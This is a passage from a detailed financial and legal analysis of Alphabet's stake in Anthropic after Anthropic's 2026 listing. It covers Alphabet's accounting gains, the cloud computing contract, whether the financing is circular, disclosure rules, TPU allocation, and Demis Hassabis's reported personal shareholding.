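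The fourth quarter should therefore bring another very large gain. Google probably still valued its 1.65 billion older shares at $58.90 in its books. Revaluing them at $83 would add about $40 billion to pre-tax profit. At $88.91, the closing price on 20 November, the gain would be about $50 billion, including a small profit on the newest shares. The actual figure will depend on the price on 31 December. After that, each $1 rise or fall in Anthropic's share price will raise or lower Alphabet's quarterly pre-tax profit by about $1.8 billion.

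The listing also removes a possible distortion, because thousands of buyers and sellers now set Anthropic's share price. While the company was private, Google could buy shares in a funding round, and the price set in that round could raise the value of the shares Google already had. The problem was limited in the Series H round, where investors other than the big cloud companies put in about $50 billion of the $65 billion.

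Alphabet may also start to name Anthropic. Its second-quarter filing names SpaceX, which is newly listed, next to an unnamed "private company". Large US investors must also publish a quarterly list of certain listed shares they hold, which is the source of the exact count of SpaceX shares. Anthropic may not appear on that list if the requirement doesn't cover Class N shares.

### The two-way flow of money

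Google's investments and Anthropic's payments run on different timetables:

| Period | Google to Anthropic | Anthropic to Google |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2025 | More than $3 billion | At least $3 billion of cloud spending promised |
| April to June 2026 | About $20 billion for preferred shares | Minimum commitment begins in April |
| November 2026 | About $10 billion for Class N shares | Payments continue, amount not public |
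| To December 2030 | Up to $10 billion more, with conditions | Payments continue |
| April 2026 to July 2033 | | At least $121.3 billion in total |

Anthropic's minimum averages $16.5 billion a year, which is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue but a larger share of Google Cloud's. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue at $30.7 billion, twice as much as a year before, and its operating profit at $11.1 billion. Anthropic's minimum averages about $4.1 billion a quarter, which would be 13% of that revenue.

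Alphabet also reports a revenue backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill. The backlog reached $567.7 billion in September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). If Alphabet includes Anthropic's whole minimum commitment, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of the backlog.

At Google Cloud's current profit margin of 36%, the entire $121.3 billion would earn Google about $44 billion before tax over more than seven years. Google may earn less than that on such a large customer. Its paper gain on Anthropic's shares was already about $114 billion at the listing price, much more than it can expect to earn from the minimum contract.

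### Is the financing circular?

In April, Google announced an investment in Anthropic together with five gigawatts of computing. Axios called it part of "the AI financing circle", a pattern the FTC's staff had called circular spending. The suspicion is that a supplier can create its own sales by funding its customers.

A hypothetical supplier invests $10 million in a start-up with no other income. The start-up spends it all on computing that costs the supplier $6 million to provide. The supplier reports $10 million of revenue and $4 million of profit, but has $6 million less in the bank. If the start-up's shares turn out to be worthless, the supplier has given its service away. Someone who looked only at the revenue would infer demand that did not exist.

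Lending to customers or investing in them to help them buy is also an ordinary business practice. A truck maker may lend a haulage company the price of a truck, which is unobjectionable if the company needs the truck, pays a normal price and can repay the loan from its own work. The arrangement misleads investors when the supplier's accounts don't make clear that the customer could not pay without the supplier's money, is buying things it doesn't need or is paying an inflated price.

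By the first of these standards, Anthropic does well over the life of the contract. The $10 billion Google invested in the spring under the March agreement would cover about seven months of the average minimum. The roughly $33 billion Google has invested so far would cover two years. Even if Anthropic drew the last $10 billion and sent every dollar back to Google, it would still need about $78 billion from elsewhere.

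Google has put about $30 billion into Anthropic in 2026, while the average minimum Anthropic owes Google for April to December comes to about $12 billion. Anthropic's actual payments are not public and may have been higher or lower. It is quite possible that Google paid Anthropic more in 2026 than it got back, and in that narrow sense was financing its own customer.

Anthropic could probably have managed without that help. Its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was more than the average minimum for a full year. Its operating loss that quarter was $567 million, so sales covered nearly all its operating costs, including computing. Some of this revenue came from its own investors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also customers. The amount Google pays as a customer is not public.

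OpenAI's position in 2025 was much closer to the imaginary start-up's. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which used figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is both OpenAI's investor and its largest computing supplier. The Microsoft bill was larger than OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI needed investors' money to pay it.

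Anthropic also has many other investors. It raised $65 billion in May and expected about $117 billion from the listing and the private placement. Google provided about $20 billion of this, or 11%. Anthropic's suppliers as a group, including Google, provided at least $41 billion. That includes $15 billion from cloud companies in the May round and the whole private placement, whose seven buyers all sell computing or chips, or help to make them. More than three-quarters of the money still came from investors that aren't suppliers.

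Anthropic clearly needs the computing, too, since it was still buying expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter.

The price is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see what Google charges per chip or per hour. In the classic abuse, a supplier overpays for a customer's shares, and the customer overpays for the supplier's product in return. Google's share purchase in the spring looks more like the reverse, since the valuation was less than half what other investors soon accepted. If Anthropic sold those shares cheaply to secure more computing, Alphabet's accounts would understate what Google earns from supplying Anthropic and overstate its investment gains.

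So the evidence does not support the charge that Google's sales to Anthropic are mostly Google's own money coming back. Alphabet's shareholders do face the risk that its $147 billion stake in Anthropic and its $121.3 billion contract with the company would lose value together. If customers abandoned Claude, the stake would fall in value and Anthropic might struggle to pay the contract's minimum.

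Alphabet's guarantees could add to that exposure. Rijo counted $98.5 billion of promises to cover other companies' data-centre and power costs if those companies fail to pay. According to its second-quarter filing, Alphabet could take over a data-centre lease after a default and use the building itself, which would limit the loss. Neither Rijo nor the filing names the tenants, so it is unclear how much of this capacity, if any, is for Anthropic.

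### Who names whom

In November, Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its business partners had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. It counted eighteen ties, treating Google's shares and its cloud contract as two. Both sides had named each other in only four:

| Who names the tie in filings | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale |
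| Only Anthropic | 8 | Google's shares, Google's cloud contract, Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai, an internet services company |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips |

Alphabet did not name Anthropic anywhere in these filings. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 filings made between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that did, most of them from investment funds. Amazon names Anthropic when it reports its gains on the company, so Nolan could report from Amazon's accounts that they came to $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter. Alphabet does not publish the same figure for Google.

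A Cape Fear Advisors comparison of seven suppliers suggests that they tend to name Anthropic in their filings when its spending with them is large relative to their revenue. All four suppliers for which Anthropic's yearly commitment equals at least 39% of revenue named it in at least one filing. Alphabet, at about 4%, and Microsoft, at about 2%, did not. Amazon is an exception, as it named Anthropic even though the figure was only 1.5%.

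Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, and size explains only Alphabet's silence about the cloud contract. But most shareholders would consider Google's stake in Anthropic important, since it was worth about $97 billion at the end of June, more than a tenth of Alphabet's total assets of $922 billion.

Rijo also found that Alphabet's third-quarter report does name Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, and values Crux AI's contract with Google at $16.8 billion. Anthropic's minimum is seven times as large. A likely reason for the difference in disclosure is that accounting rules require a company to disclose more about a venture it can influence than about one in which it holds only non-voting shares.

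Alphabet published the amount it had promised to invest and the general conditions, and anyone who knew about the Anthropic deal could recognise it. But a shareholder who read only Alphabet's filings could not learn which company accounted for tens of billions of dollars of profit, or that the same company was a major cloud customer and a competitor of Gemini.

### Why Google is not a "related person"

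Anthropic's prospectus names Google, but not in the sections on principal holders and related persons, where a reader would first look for insiders' deals. Cape Fear Advisors points out that those sections cover holders of voting securities, which leaves out the investors with the largest supply contracts.

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rulebook, requires a company to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, their close family, and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of the company's voting securities. The SEC defines voting securities as those whose holders can currently vote to elect directors.

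Google's Class N shares do not meet that definition, because they carry no vote in those elections. The commission also counts voting shares that an investor has a right to acquire within 60 days. Google's shares do not meet this test either, because they generally gain votes only when Google sells them to someone else.

Anthropic has at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares, so a fund with 475 million of them would reach the 5% line. Google has almost four times that many shares but does not reach the line because of the kind of shares it holds. The rule therefore does not apply to Google's contract, even though the contract's minimum value is about a million times the $120,000 threshold.

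The rule is sensibly aimed at people who can use their votes or position to get a good deal from the company at other shareholders' expense. Google can't vote out a director who refuses it such a deal, but as a supplier it may have more bargaining power than a fund with 6% of the votes.

Google's contracts are still easy to find in the prospectus, where Anthropic discloses the minimum commitment, the ownership cap and the risk of conflicts of interest. But the rule provides no check on how Anthropic approves them. Item 404 requires a company to describe how it reviews deals with related persons, commonly by requiring approval from directors who have no stake in the outcome. Anthropic can choose to review its deals with Google the same way, but Item 404 does not require it to disclose whether it does.

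## Google's conduct as investor, supplier and rival

Securities rules don't require Anthropic to explain how it approves its deals with Google, so outsiders must judge the relationship mostly by what Google does. Google has continued to compete with Claude while selling Anthropic the chips it needs to improve Claude. It is harder to tell whether Google would have competed more aggressively without its stake.

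### What Anthropic warns investors about

Anthropic warns in its prospectus about conflicts because Google is its investor, customer, distribution partner and competitor at once. If Google delivered late as a supplier, it would lose revenue, but unlike an ordinary supplier it could benefit because the delay could give Gemini time to catch up. Google also sells Claude to its cloud customers and could use that position to offer them Gemini instead. As an investor with a right to advise Anthropic's management, it might learn of plans that would be useful to a competitor.

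A late delivery would probably hurt Anthropic's research more than its current products. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In a shortage, Anthropic would have good reason to serve paying customers first and delay research. That delay could weaken it against its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to them unless its models can speed up their own improvement.

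The same figures mean that much of the computing Google sells to Anthropic probably goes into building Gemini's next competitor.

### Gemini against Claude

In April 2026, the month of the $40 billion announcement, Google DeepMind was trying to catch up with Claude at writing software and had formed what employees called a "strike team", according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*. Internal assessments had found Claude better at coding, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had personally raised the alarm. The account is second-hand, but a Google spokesperson later acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and had teams working on it. Coding was already a valuable market, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

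Only months before, in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 model had outperformed all its rivals, and OpenAI had declared an internal emergency in response. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 7 August 2026) said that Google had quietly cancelled the model. A Google spokesperson told Nolan, whose article came out on 10 August, that it was still in testing. Google released several smaller models in the meantime and went on to Gemini 4, which by December was one of the strongest models available to the public.

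The engineers who spoke to Nolan attributed Google's lag in coding to competing priorities. One said that in the summer of 2025 the company was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and failed to make coding a priority. Deliberately falling behind to help Anthropic would also have been a poor strategy, because a weaker Gemini loses customers to OpenAI as well as to Anthropic.

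The two companies also compete for people. John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, the same week that Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called both moves genuine defections from one laboratory to another. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were planning to follow Jumper within days. Adler had worked on Google's effort to catch up with Anthropic in coding.

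Researchers who make such moves bring knowledge that no investment or cloud contract covers. Axios pointed out that top researchers know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments. In these cases the knowledge went from Google to Anthropic, while critics of Google's investment usually fear the reverse.

Engineers told Nolan that Google offered large retention and equity bonuses to keep staff, but that some colleagues wanted shares in a laboratory before it went public. Google had helped make Anthropic's shares attractive by investing in the company and supplying it with chips.

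### Selling Claude next to Gemini

Google Cloud offers Claude alongside Gemini on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. The Next Web names Shopify, Replit and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that get Claude this way.

Kan and colleagues at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis credit Claude and other outside models with much of the platform's strength. Gemini's direct sales to developers were slowing. The volume of text these developers sent through Gemini grew by 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 38% in the second.

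Anthropic in turn relies heavily on cloud companies to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in the following shares of its revenue, according to EconoTimes:

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First nine months of 2025 | 48% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

The latest share, 44%, comes to about $14.6 billion of sales across all the marketplaces. Google's part of that is not public. The share fell from 48% because direct sales grew faster than marketplace sales over the year.

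A marketplace bills the customer, takes its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, so the operator learns who is buying Claude and how much they spend. If Google stopped selling Claude, customers could buy it from Anthropic or through Amazon, but a company that runs all its systems on Google Cloud might find it easier to switch to Gemini.

If Google kept Claude away from its cloud customers, it would lose its fees and perhaps some customers who chose its cloud because it had Claude. In April it set up a $750 million fund to help consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte build AI agents on its platform, and The Next Web expected those agents to use Claude more and more. Google probably would not have set the fund up that way if it had wanted to keep Claude from its customers.

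### Who decides where the TPUs go

Google doesn't have enough TPUs for everyone who wants them, and Pichai is closely involved in allocating them. In April 2026 he told Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison, that he set aside an hour every week for this and could see how much computing each project and team was using. Google plans for the needs of its cloud business and its own teams in advance, which includes signing long-term contracts with customers. Pichai said that anything Google commits to a customer is "sacrosanct".

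In October Pichai said that Google allocates computing capacity to Google DeepMind's frontier research first and then plans for its other businesses. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, but did not say how much revenue or capacity was involved.

The two statements are compatible because they apply at different times. Google plans capacity two to three years ahead, and at that stage it gives DeepMind priority. Once Google has signed a contract with Anthropic, it owes Anthropic the capacity even if DeepMind later wants more. A shortage should therefore mainly affect people with neither a contract nor a top-priority project. Pichai said a new cloud customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

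Google's own researchers with unusual ideas also have to compete for its computing power. In Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google. Andrew Dai, one of the researchers the article describes, wanted to improve how Gemini understands images. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google and left to start a company. Anna Goldie said Google offered her more computing power to stay, but she left and found about as much elsewhere.

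Some researchers told Bloomberg they felt they were losing out to paying customers. But Dai also recalled that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months to free up chips for a large training run of its own, not for Anthropic. Dai and Goldie now run start-ups, which gives them a reason to describe Google as a hard place to get things done, though their accounts agree.

CNBC heard similar complaints in August. One of its sources said Google allocates capacity years ahead but priorities can change with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google disputes that it leaves its laboratory short of computing capacity. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reported that Pichai has called computing for frontier models the company's "first priority".

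Kan and colleagues think Google has put its cloud business ahead of DeepMind. They estimate that more than 20% of all the TPUs Google ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic in direct sales, in addition to the hundreds of thousands Anthropic already rents. They criticize Google for signing long sales contracts that give it no way to get the chips back for DeepMind. SpaceX, by contrast, kept the right to cancel its contracts with Anthropic. When an interviewer asked Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, why he sold computing to a competitor of Gemini, he answered that Google is a "platform company".

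SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to investors, and some are very confident. The same article put the odds of Google ever again having the best model at zero, which looks rash after Gemini 4. But the firm's estimates don't contradict Pichai. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic will overtake Google DeepMind as the biggest user of TPUs by 2029, which implies that DeepMind uses more today. DeepMind can have priority while Anthropic's share keeps growing.

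Google is trying to expand the supply of computing capacity. The investor Tunguz noted from its July earnings call that it had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that it has also begun selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centres. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, wrote that Google's guarantees of other companies' data-centre leases help it sell those chips. But new capacity arrives slowly, and Pichai said that today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024.

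### What Google gains by helping a rival

Google owns all of Gemini and a small part of Anthropic, so a dollar of value means more to it in Gemini. If Google gives up $1 to do Anthropic a favour, and Anthropic becomes $1 more valuable, Google gets back only its share of that dollar. To break even, it needs Anthropic to gain 1 divided by Google's share:

| Measure of Google's stake | Google's share | Google recovers from each $1 | Anthropic must gain |
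|---|---|---|---|
| Projection just before the listing | 13.7% | About 14 cents | 7.3 times the cost |
| Final prospectus | 13.4% | About 13 cents | 7.5 times the cost |
| Fully diluted | Just under 10% | About 10 cents | Just over 10 times the cost |

A plain discount fails this test. If Google cut Anthropic's bill by $100, Anthropic would gain $100 and Google would lose $86.60 after counting the rise in the value of its Anthropic shares. But Google could profit from a favour that was worth far more to Anthropic than it cost Google. For example, delivering some chips a month early might cost Google $1 million and save Anthropic $8 million in short-term rentals.

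Selling computing is different because Google gets paid for it. At Google Cloud's operating margin of 36%, $100 of sales to Anthropic would bring Google about $36 of profit. Suppose the computing also helps Claude take business that Gemini would otherwise have had. The sale is still worthwhile for Google if

cloud profit + 13.4% of Anthropic's gain > Gemini's loss

where Anthropic's gain is what remains after it has paid for the computing. For each $100 of computing, the break-even points are:

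| Gemini's loss | Gain Anthropic needs, ignoring cloud profit | Gain Anthropic needs, with $36 of cloud profit |
|---|---|---|
| $36 | $269 | Nothing |
| $50 | $373 | $104 |
| $100 | $746 | $478 |

If Gemini loses $50, the required gain falls from 7.5 times that loss to about twice it. If Gemini loses $36 or less, the sale pays even if Google's Anthropic shares don't rise. The cloud profit therefore explains better than the stake why Google sells Anthropic so much computing.

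The margin is a rough guide. SemiAnalysis has argued that Google Cloud's margins are overstated because they exclude what DeepMind spends on training. That is a fair criticism of Google's AI business as a whole, but that spending isn't a cost of serving Anthropic. Complete TPU systems earn a lower margin than cloud rentals. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak assumes a gross margin of 30% on them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. At that margin, a $100 sale would be worthwhile on profit alone only if Gemini lost less than $30 as a result.

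The scarcity of chips matters more, because if another customer would pay the same price for them, Google can earn the $36 without Anthropic. In that case, cloud profit explains why Google sells chips to outsiders instead of giving them all to DeepMind, but not why it should sell them to Anthropic in particular. To choose between two equally good customers, Google must again weigh its 13.4% of Anthropic's gain against any extra harm to Gemini. But few customers can promise $121.3 billion, and Meta, another large buyer of TPUs, also makes AI models.

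Gemini's loss from a sale is also easy to overstate. Anthropic could buy at least some of the computing capacity elsewhere, so Google should count only the business that Gemini would have kept if Google had refused to sell.

Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annual revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They expect Google's outside sales of AI computing and TPUs to reach about $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, with operating margins in the high 30s. That would mean an annual profit of more than $70 billion, several times Gemini's current revenue. This compares a forecast with a current figure and probably leaves out Gemini's value to Google's search business, but it suggests why Google's management might accept some damage to Gemini.

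The stake also slightly weakens Google's incentive to take customers from Claude. If Gemini won a customer worth $100 from Claude, Google would gain $100 and lose $13.40 on its Anthropic shares. The net gain of $86.60 is still a strong reason to compete. A similar customer won from OpenAI would bring Google the full $100, which could lead it to target OpenAI first, but the strike team's focus on Claude suggests that it hasn't done so.

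### The case for the arrangement and the case against it

Supporters can say that Google profits whether Gemini or Claude does well, because it earns Gemini's revenue directly and makes money from Claude through chips, marketplace fees and its shares in Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud and the applications. Dan Niles, a Google shareholder, compared the best models to a Ferrari and said a Ford would do for most work.

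*Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic gets capacity it urgently needs and doesn't have to rely on Google alone, because it made a similar deal with Amazon in the same month. Google also supplies other AI laboratories. *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* (Mowry, 2026), a Google announcement, states that nearly every major AI laboratory uses Google Cloud.

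The case against the arrangement is that Google could do real damage without breaking a contract or leaving much evidence. A late shipment looks the same whether the cause is a shortage of parts or a decision to help Gemini. A half-hearted effort at coding looks like bad management. Google doesn't need a vote in Anthropic to do either. Existing contracts and business incentives limit each of these dangers to some extent:

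| Fear | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Google slows deliveries to help Gemini | Google would lose revenue, and Anthropic can end the contract over a serious breach | Anthropic could not quickly replace several gigawatts |
| Google steers Claude's customers to Gemini | Anthropic makes 56% of its sales outside the marketplaces, and Amazon sells Claude too | Google still bills its own cloud customers and knows who they are |
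| Google stops trying to beat Claude | Google owns only 13.4% of Anthropic, and OpenAI would take customers from a weaker Gemini | Outsiders can't measure how hard Google is trying |
| Google learns Anthropic's plans | Google had no board seat or observer in the 2025 court papers | Google has to know how much capacity Anthropic will need |

Anthropic is best protected against slow deliveries, because it would notice a missing gigawatt and could go to court.

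Anthropic's protection is weakest for information about its future capacity needs. Google could forbid its cloud staff to pass this information to Google DeepMind, and such internal barriers are common in banks and law firms. Whether Google has one is not clear from the published contract terms. Even a strict barrier would not cover Pichai, who funds the cloud business's plans and decides how much computing Google DeepMind gets.

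## Hassabis's stake: the rules on executives who own part of a rival

If Hassabis kept his reported Anthropic shares while he ran Google DeepMind, he had a personal financial interest in a competitor's success. A barrier between Google's cloud staff and its AI laboratory would not resolve this conflict, because both interests were his own. Google doesn't ban such investments outright, but it expects employees to have them reviewed. It is not publicly known whether Hassabis had his reviewed.

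### Google's rule on personal investments

Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* has no passage on personal investments. It contains only a general test, under which employees should ask whether an action could give them, or appear to give them, a reason to benefit themselves at Alphabet's expense. Employees of subsidiaries have to follow their own employer's code.

Google has a more detailed code, which almost certainly covers Hassabis. Under the current version, employees should avoid investing in Google's competitors or business partners if the investment might lead them, or seem to lead them, to act in a way that "could harm Google". Anthropic is both a competitor and a partner. Whether a particular holding is acceptable depends on how the two businesses are related, whether the employee can influence that relationship, and five other factors:

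| Factor in Google's code | Hassabis and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the employee's role and the other company's business | Almost complete once he took charge of Gemini |
| Significance of the investment, including its size relative to the employee's net worth | Unknown |
| Whether the company is public or private | Private until 19 November 2026 |
| Percentage owned | Unknown, probably very small |
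| Power to manage or control the company | Very little, since the founders and the Trust control Anthropic |

The second and fourth factors can support opposite conclusions. For example, the imaginary investor whose $1 million in the Series A became $323 million would own only 0.03% of Anthropic, or about 3.9 million shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17 a share (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), so the investor would have gained another $55 million that day.

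Google also warns employees that a harmless situation can become a conflict as circumstances change. In 2021, Anthropic sold no products and DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory. Google and Anthropic signed their side letter in October 2022. In 2023, Anthropic released Claude and Hassabis took over Google's combined AI laboratory. An investment that raised no concerns in 2021 would have needed a new review by 2023.

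Employees who may have a conflict are supposed to discuss it with their manager and with Google's Ethics & Business Integrity team. If Hassabis followed this procedure, his manager, Pichai, knew about the stake while deciding how many chips Google could spare for Anthropic.

The ethics team periodically reports to a compliance committee on the cases it has approved for vice presidents and above. Cases involving executive officers and directors go to a committee of the board. Google does not publish either set of reports, so outsiders can't tell an approved holding from one that an employee never mentioned.

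### Is Hassabis an executive officer of Alphabet?

Securities rules require more disclosure from a listed company's executive officers than from its other managers. Hassabis was not one of Alphabet's executive officers on 6 April 2026, six weeks before the newspaper report. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists five: Pichai, Anat Ashkenazi, Ruth Porat, Philipp Schindler and Kent Walker.

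The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines executive officers as a company's president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis arguably met this definition, but Alphabet's list of executive officers omits him. It also omits Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, so Alphabet seems to interpret the definition narrowly for everyone.

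Hassabis's position has been less clear since August, when he became chief scientist of Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, did not report whether the board now considers him an executive officer. He has few direct reports, which suggests he isn't one, but his work with Pichai on strategy suggests he could be. Alphabet's next proxy statement, due in spring 2027, should show whether he is one.

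Even if Hassabis is an executive officer, he probably doesn't have to make his Anthropic stake public. Executive officers have to report their holdings and trades of their own company's stock, but they don't have to publish their other investments.

Alphabet's executive officers must also tell the company about potential related-party transactions, which are deals between Alphabet and someone close to it. The Audit Committee has to approve these deals. However, Alphabet does not count a deal as a related-party transaction if the officer's only interest is a stake of less than 5% in the other company. An executive officer could therefore own 4% of Anthropic, worth about $44 billion at the listing price, without the policy requiring the committee to review Google's $121.3 billion computing contract with Anthropic. The SEC's exemption covers stakes of up to 10%.

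Hassabis's stake is almost certainly far below both limits, since Schmidt reportedly invested tens of millions of dollars and owns only about 1%. Google's code is therefore stricter for him, because it considers how much the investment matters to the person who holds it.

Alphabet's board must approve any waiver of the company's code for an executive officer, and Alphabet publishes such waivers on its website. But a holding that complies with the code doesn't need a waiver.

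### Legal duties in Delaware and Britain

Alphabet is a Delaware corporation. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe a corporation the same duties as its directors. These include the duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own when they act for it.

Owning shares in a competitor doesn't by itself breach this duty. Hassabis would have breached it if, for example, he had pushed Google to give Anthropic a generous contract to raise the value of his shares, or had passed Google's confidential plans to Anthropic. There is no public evidence that he did either.

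An officer can also breach the duty by taking an opportunity that belonged to the company. In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the same court set out what judges should consider:

- whether the company could afford the opportunity
- whether it was in the company's line of business
- whether the company had an interest or a reasonable expectation in it
- whether taking it would put the officer in conflict with the company

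Google could easily have afforded an early investment in Anthropic. The other questions depend on when Hassabis invested and how he learned of the opportunity. If Anthropic's founders offered him shares personally, before Google had shown any interest, a claim against him would be weak. Google also later bought far more shares than any angel investor could have, so his purchase didn't prevent Google from investing. Google's code has a similar rule that business opportunities employees discover through their work belong first to Google.

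Delaware's rules on officers' duties may not apply to Hassabis. He ran a unit of Google, which may not have made him a corporate officer in the legal sense. Google is also a limited liability company, and Delaware lets the owners of such a company restrict or remove these duties by agreement. But he would still owe his employer loyalty as an employee.

British law is stricter for company directors. Under section 175 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must avoid any situation in which they have an interest that conflicts, or might conflict, with the company's interests. A director can therefore breach the section without misusing their position. The two main defences are that nobody could reasonably expect the situation to lead to a conflict, or that the other directors authorised it.

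The section probably doesn't apply to Hassabis, because he doesn't appear to have been a director of the relevant British companies. Companies House, Britain's company register, shows that he stopped being a director of DeepMind Technologies Limited on 3 February 2014, just after Google agreed to buy it. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names only two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. They were also the only directors of Isomorphic Labs Limited in November 2025. Companies House showed no resignations from that board, so Hassabis had never been on it, although he was the company's chief executive.

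Hassabis may have rejoined DeepMind's board for a time between 2014 and 2024. A court can treat someone as a director if they act as one without the title, but running the research would not be enough by itself. According to its accounts, DeepMind leaves daily operating decisions to its managers, and other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce. Hassabis's duties in Britain therefore come mainly from his employment contract, which is not public.

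### The decisions that his stake could have affected

| Decision | How the stake could matter | Did Hassabis take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's investments in Anthropic | More money makes Anthropic stronger and could raise the value of his shares | Unknown |
| Supplying TPUs | Anthropic needs chips that his own laboratory also wanted | Unknown; Pichai has described his own role |
| Competing with Claude | A better Gemini could reduce Anthropic's value | Yes, as head of Google DeepMind |
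| Hiring and keeping researchers | Anthropic gains when it recruits Google's staff | Likely in general, unknown for those who joined Anthropic |
| Public positions on AI policy | New rules could help or hurt both companies | Yes |

Hassabis, who heads Google's AI research, would have been an obvious person to consult about Anthropic before Google invested, but it isn't known whether anyone at Google asked him. The Financial Times described Google's investment as separate from his own and did not report that he had any role in it.

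If Hassabis asked for more TPU chips for his researchers, as the head of any laboratory would, he was arguing against his own financial interest in Anthropic. Had that interest influenced him, he would have been unusually generous towards Anthropic, and nobody has reported that he was.

Competition with Claude is the clearest case because it was central to Hassabis's job from 2023. But Albergotti's sources said that over at least a year he had shifted responsibility for the Gemini models and consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu. Albergotti also estimated that in August 2026 Google's models were about six months behind the best ones at coding, an area where Claude was strong.

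Hassabis's preference for science and Google's focus on search and chat explain these facts better than the suspicion that he held back in competing with Claude. Gemini 3 also beat Claude in late 2025, while he was in charge.

The researchers who left for Anthropic included some of Hassabis's close colleagues. Fortune (2026) described Jumper, Adler and Pritzel as AlphaFold veterans based in London. Whether Hassabis tried to keep them isn't public. Even if he owned Anthropic shares, three researchers could hardly have changed the value of a trillion-dollar company enough to matter to him.

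His stakes in smaller companies could create a sharper conflict of interest over staff. He is an investor in David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, where one good hire from Google DeepMind might make a noticeable difference. Google seems to accept such ties. In August, Alphabet became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, the company that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left to start, and Nolan reported that it would also supply computing.

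In July 2026, Hassabis called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Such a body would probably affect Google and Anthropic in similar ways, so his interests in the two companies did not necessarily conflict. But officials who hear an executive's advice on regulation may want to know which companies he owns shares in. They could have read about his Anthropic stake in the press by July, but not before 19 May.

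### The usual remedies

The mildest remedy is for the employee to disclose the holding to the employer. The next mildest is to require approval from someone with no stake in the matter, who decides whether the employee may keep the holding and on what conditions.

Alphabet rents hangar space to LTA Research & Exploration, an airship company owned by an entity affiliated with Sergey Brin. Brin is a co-founder and director of Alphabet, and has pushed Google to catch up with Claude at coding. Alphabet charged LTA about $8.4 million between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Alphabet's Audit Committee compared the price with market rents, an independent property firm checked the comparison, and Alphabet disclosed the arrangement in its proxy statement.

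This worked because a hangar has a market rent. An audit committee would have no comparable figure for judging whether the head of a laboratory tried hard enough to beat a competitor.

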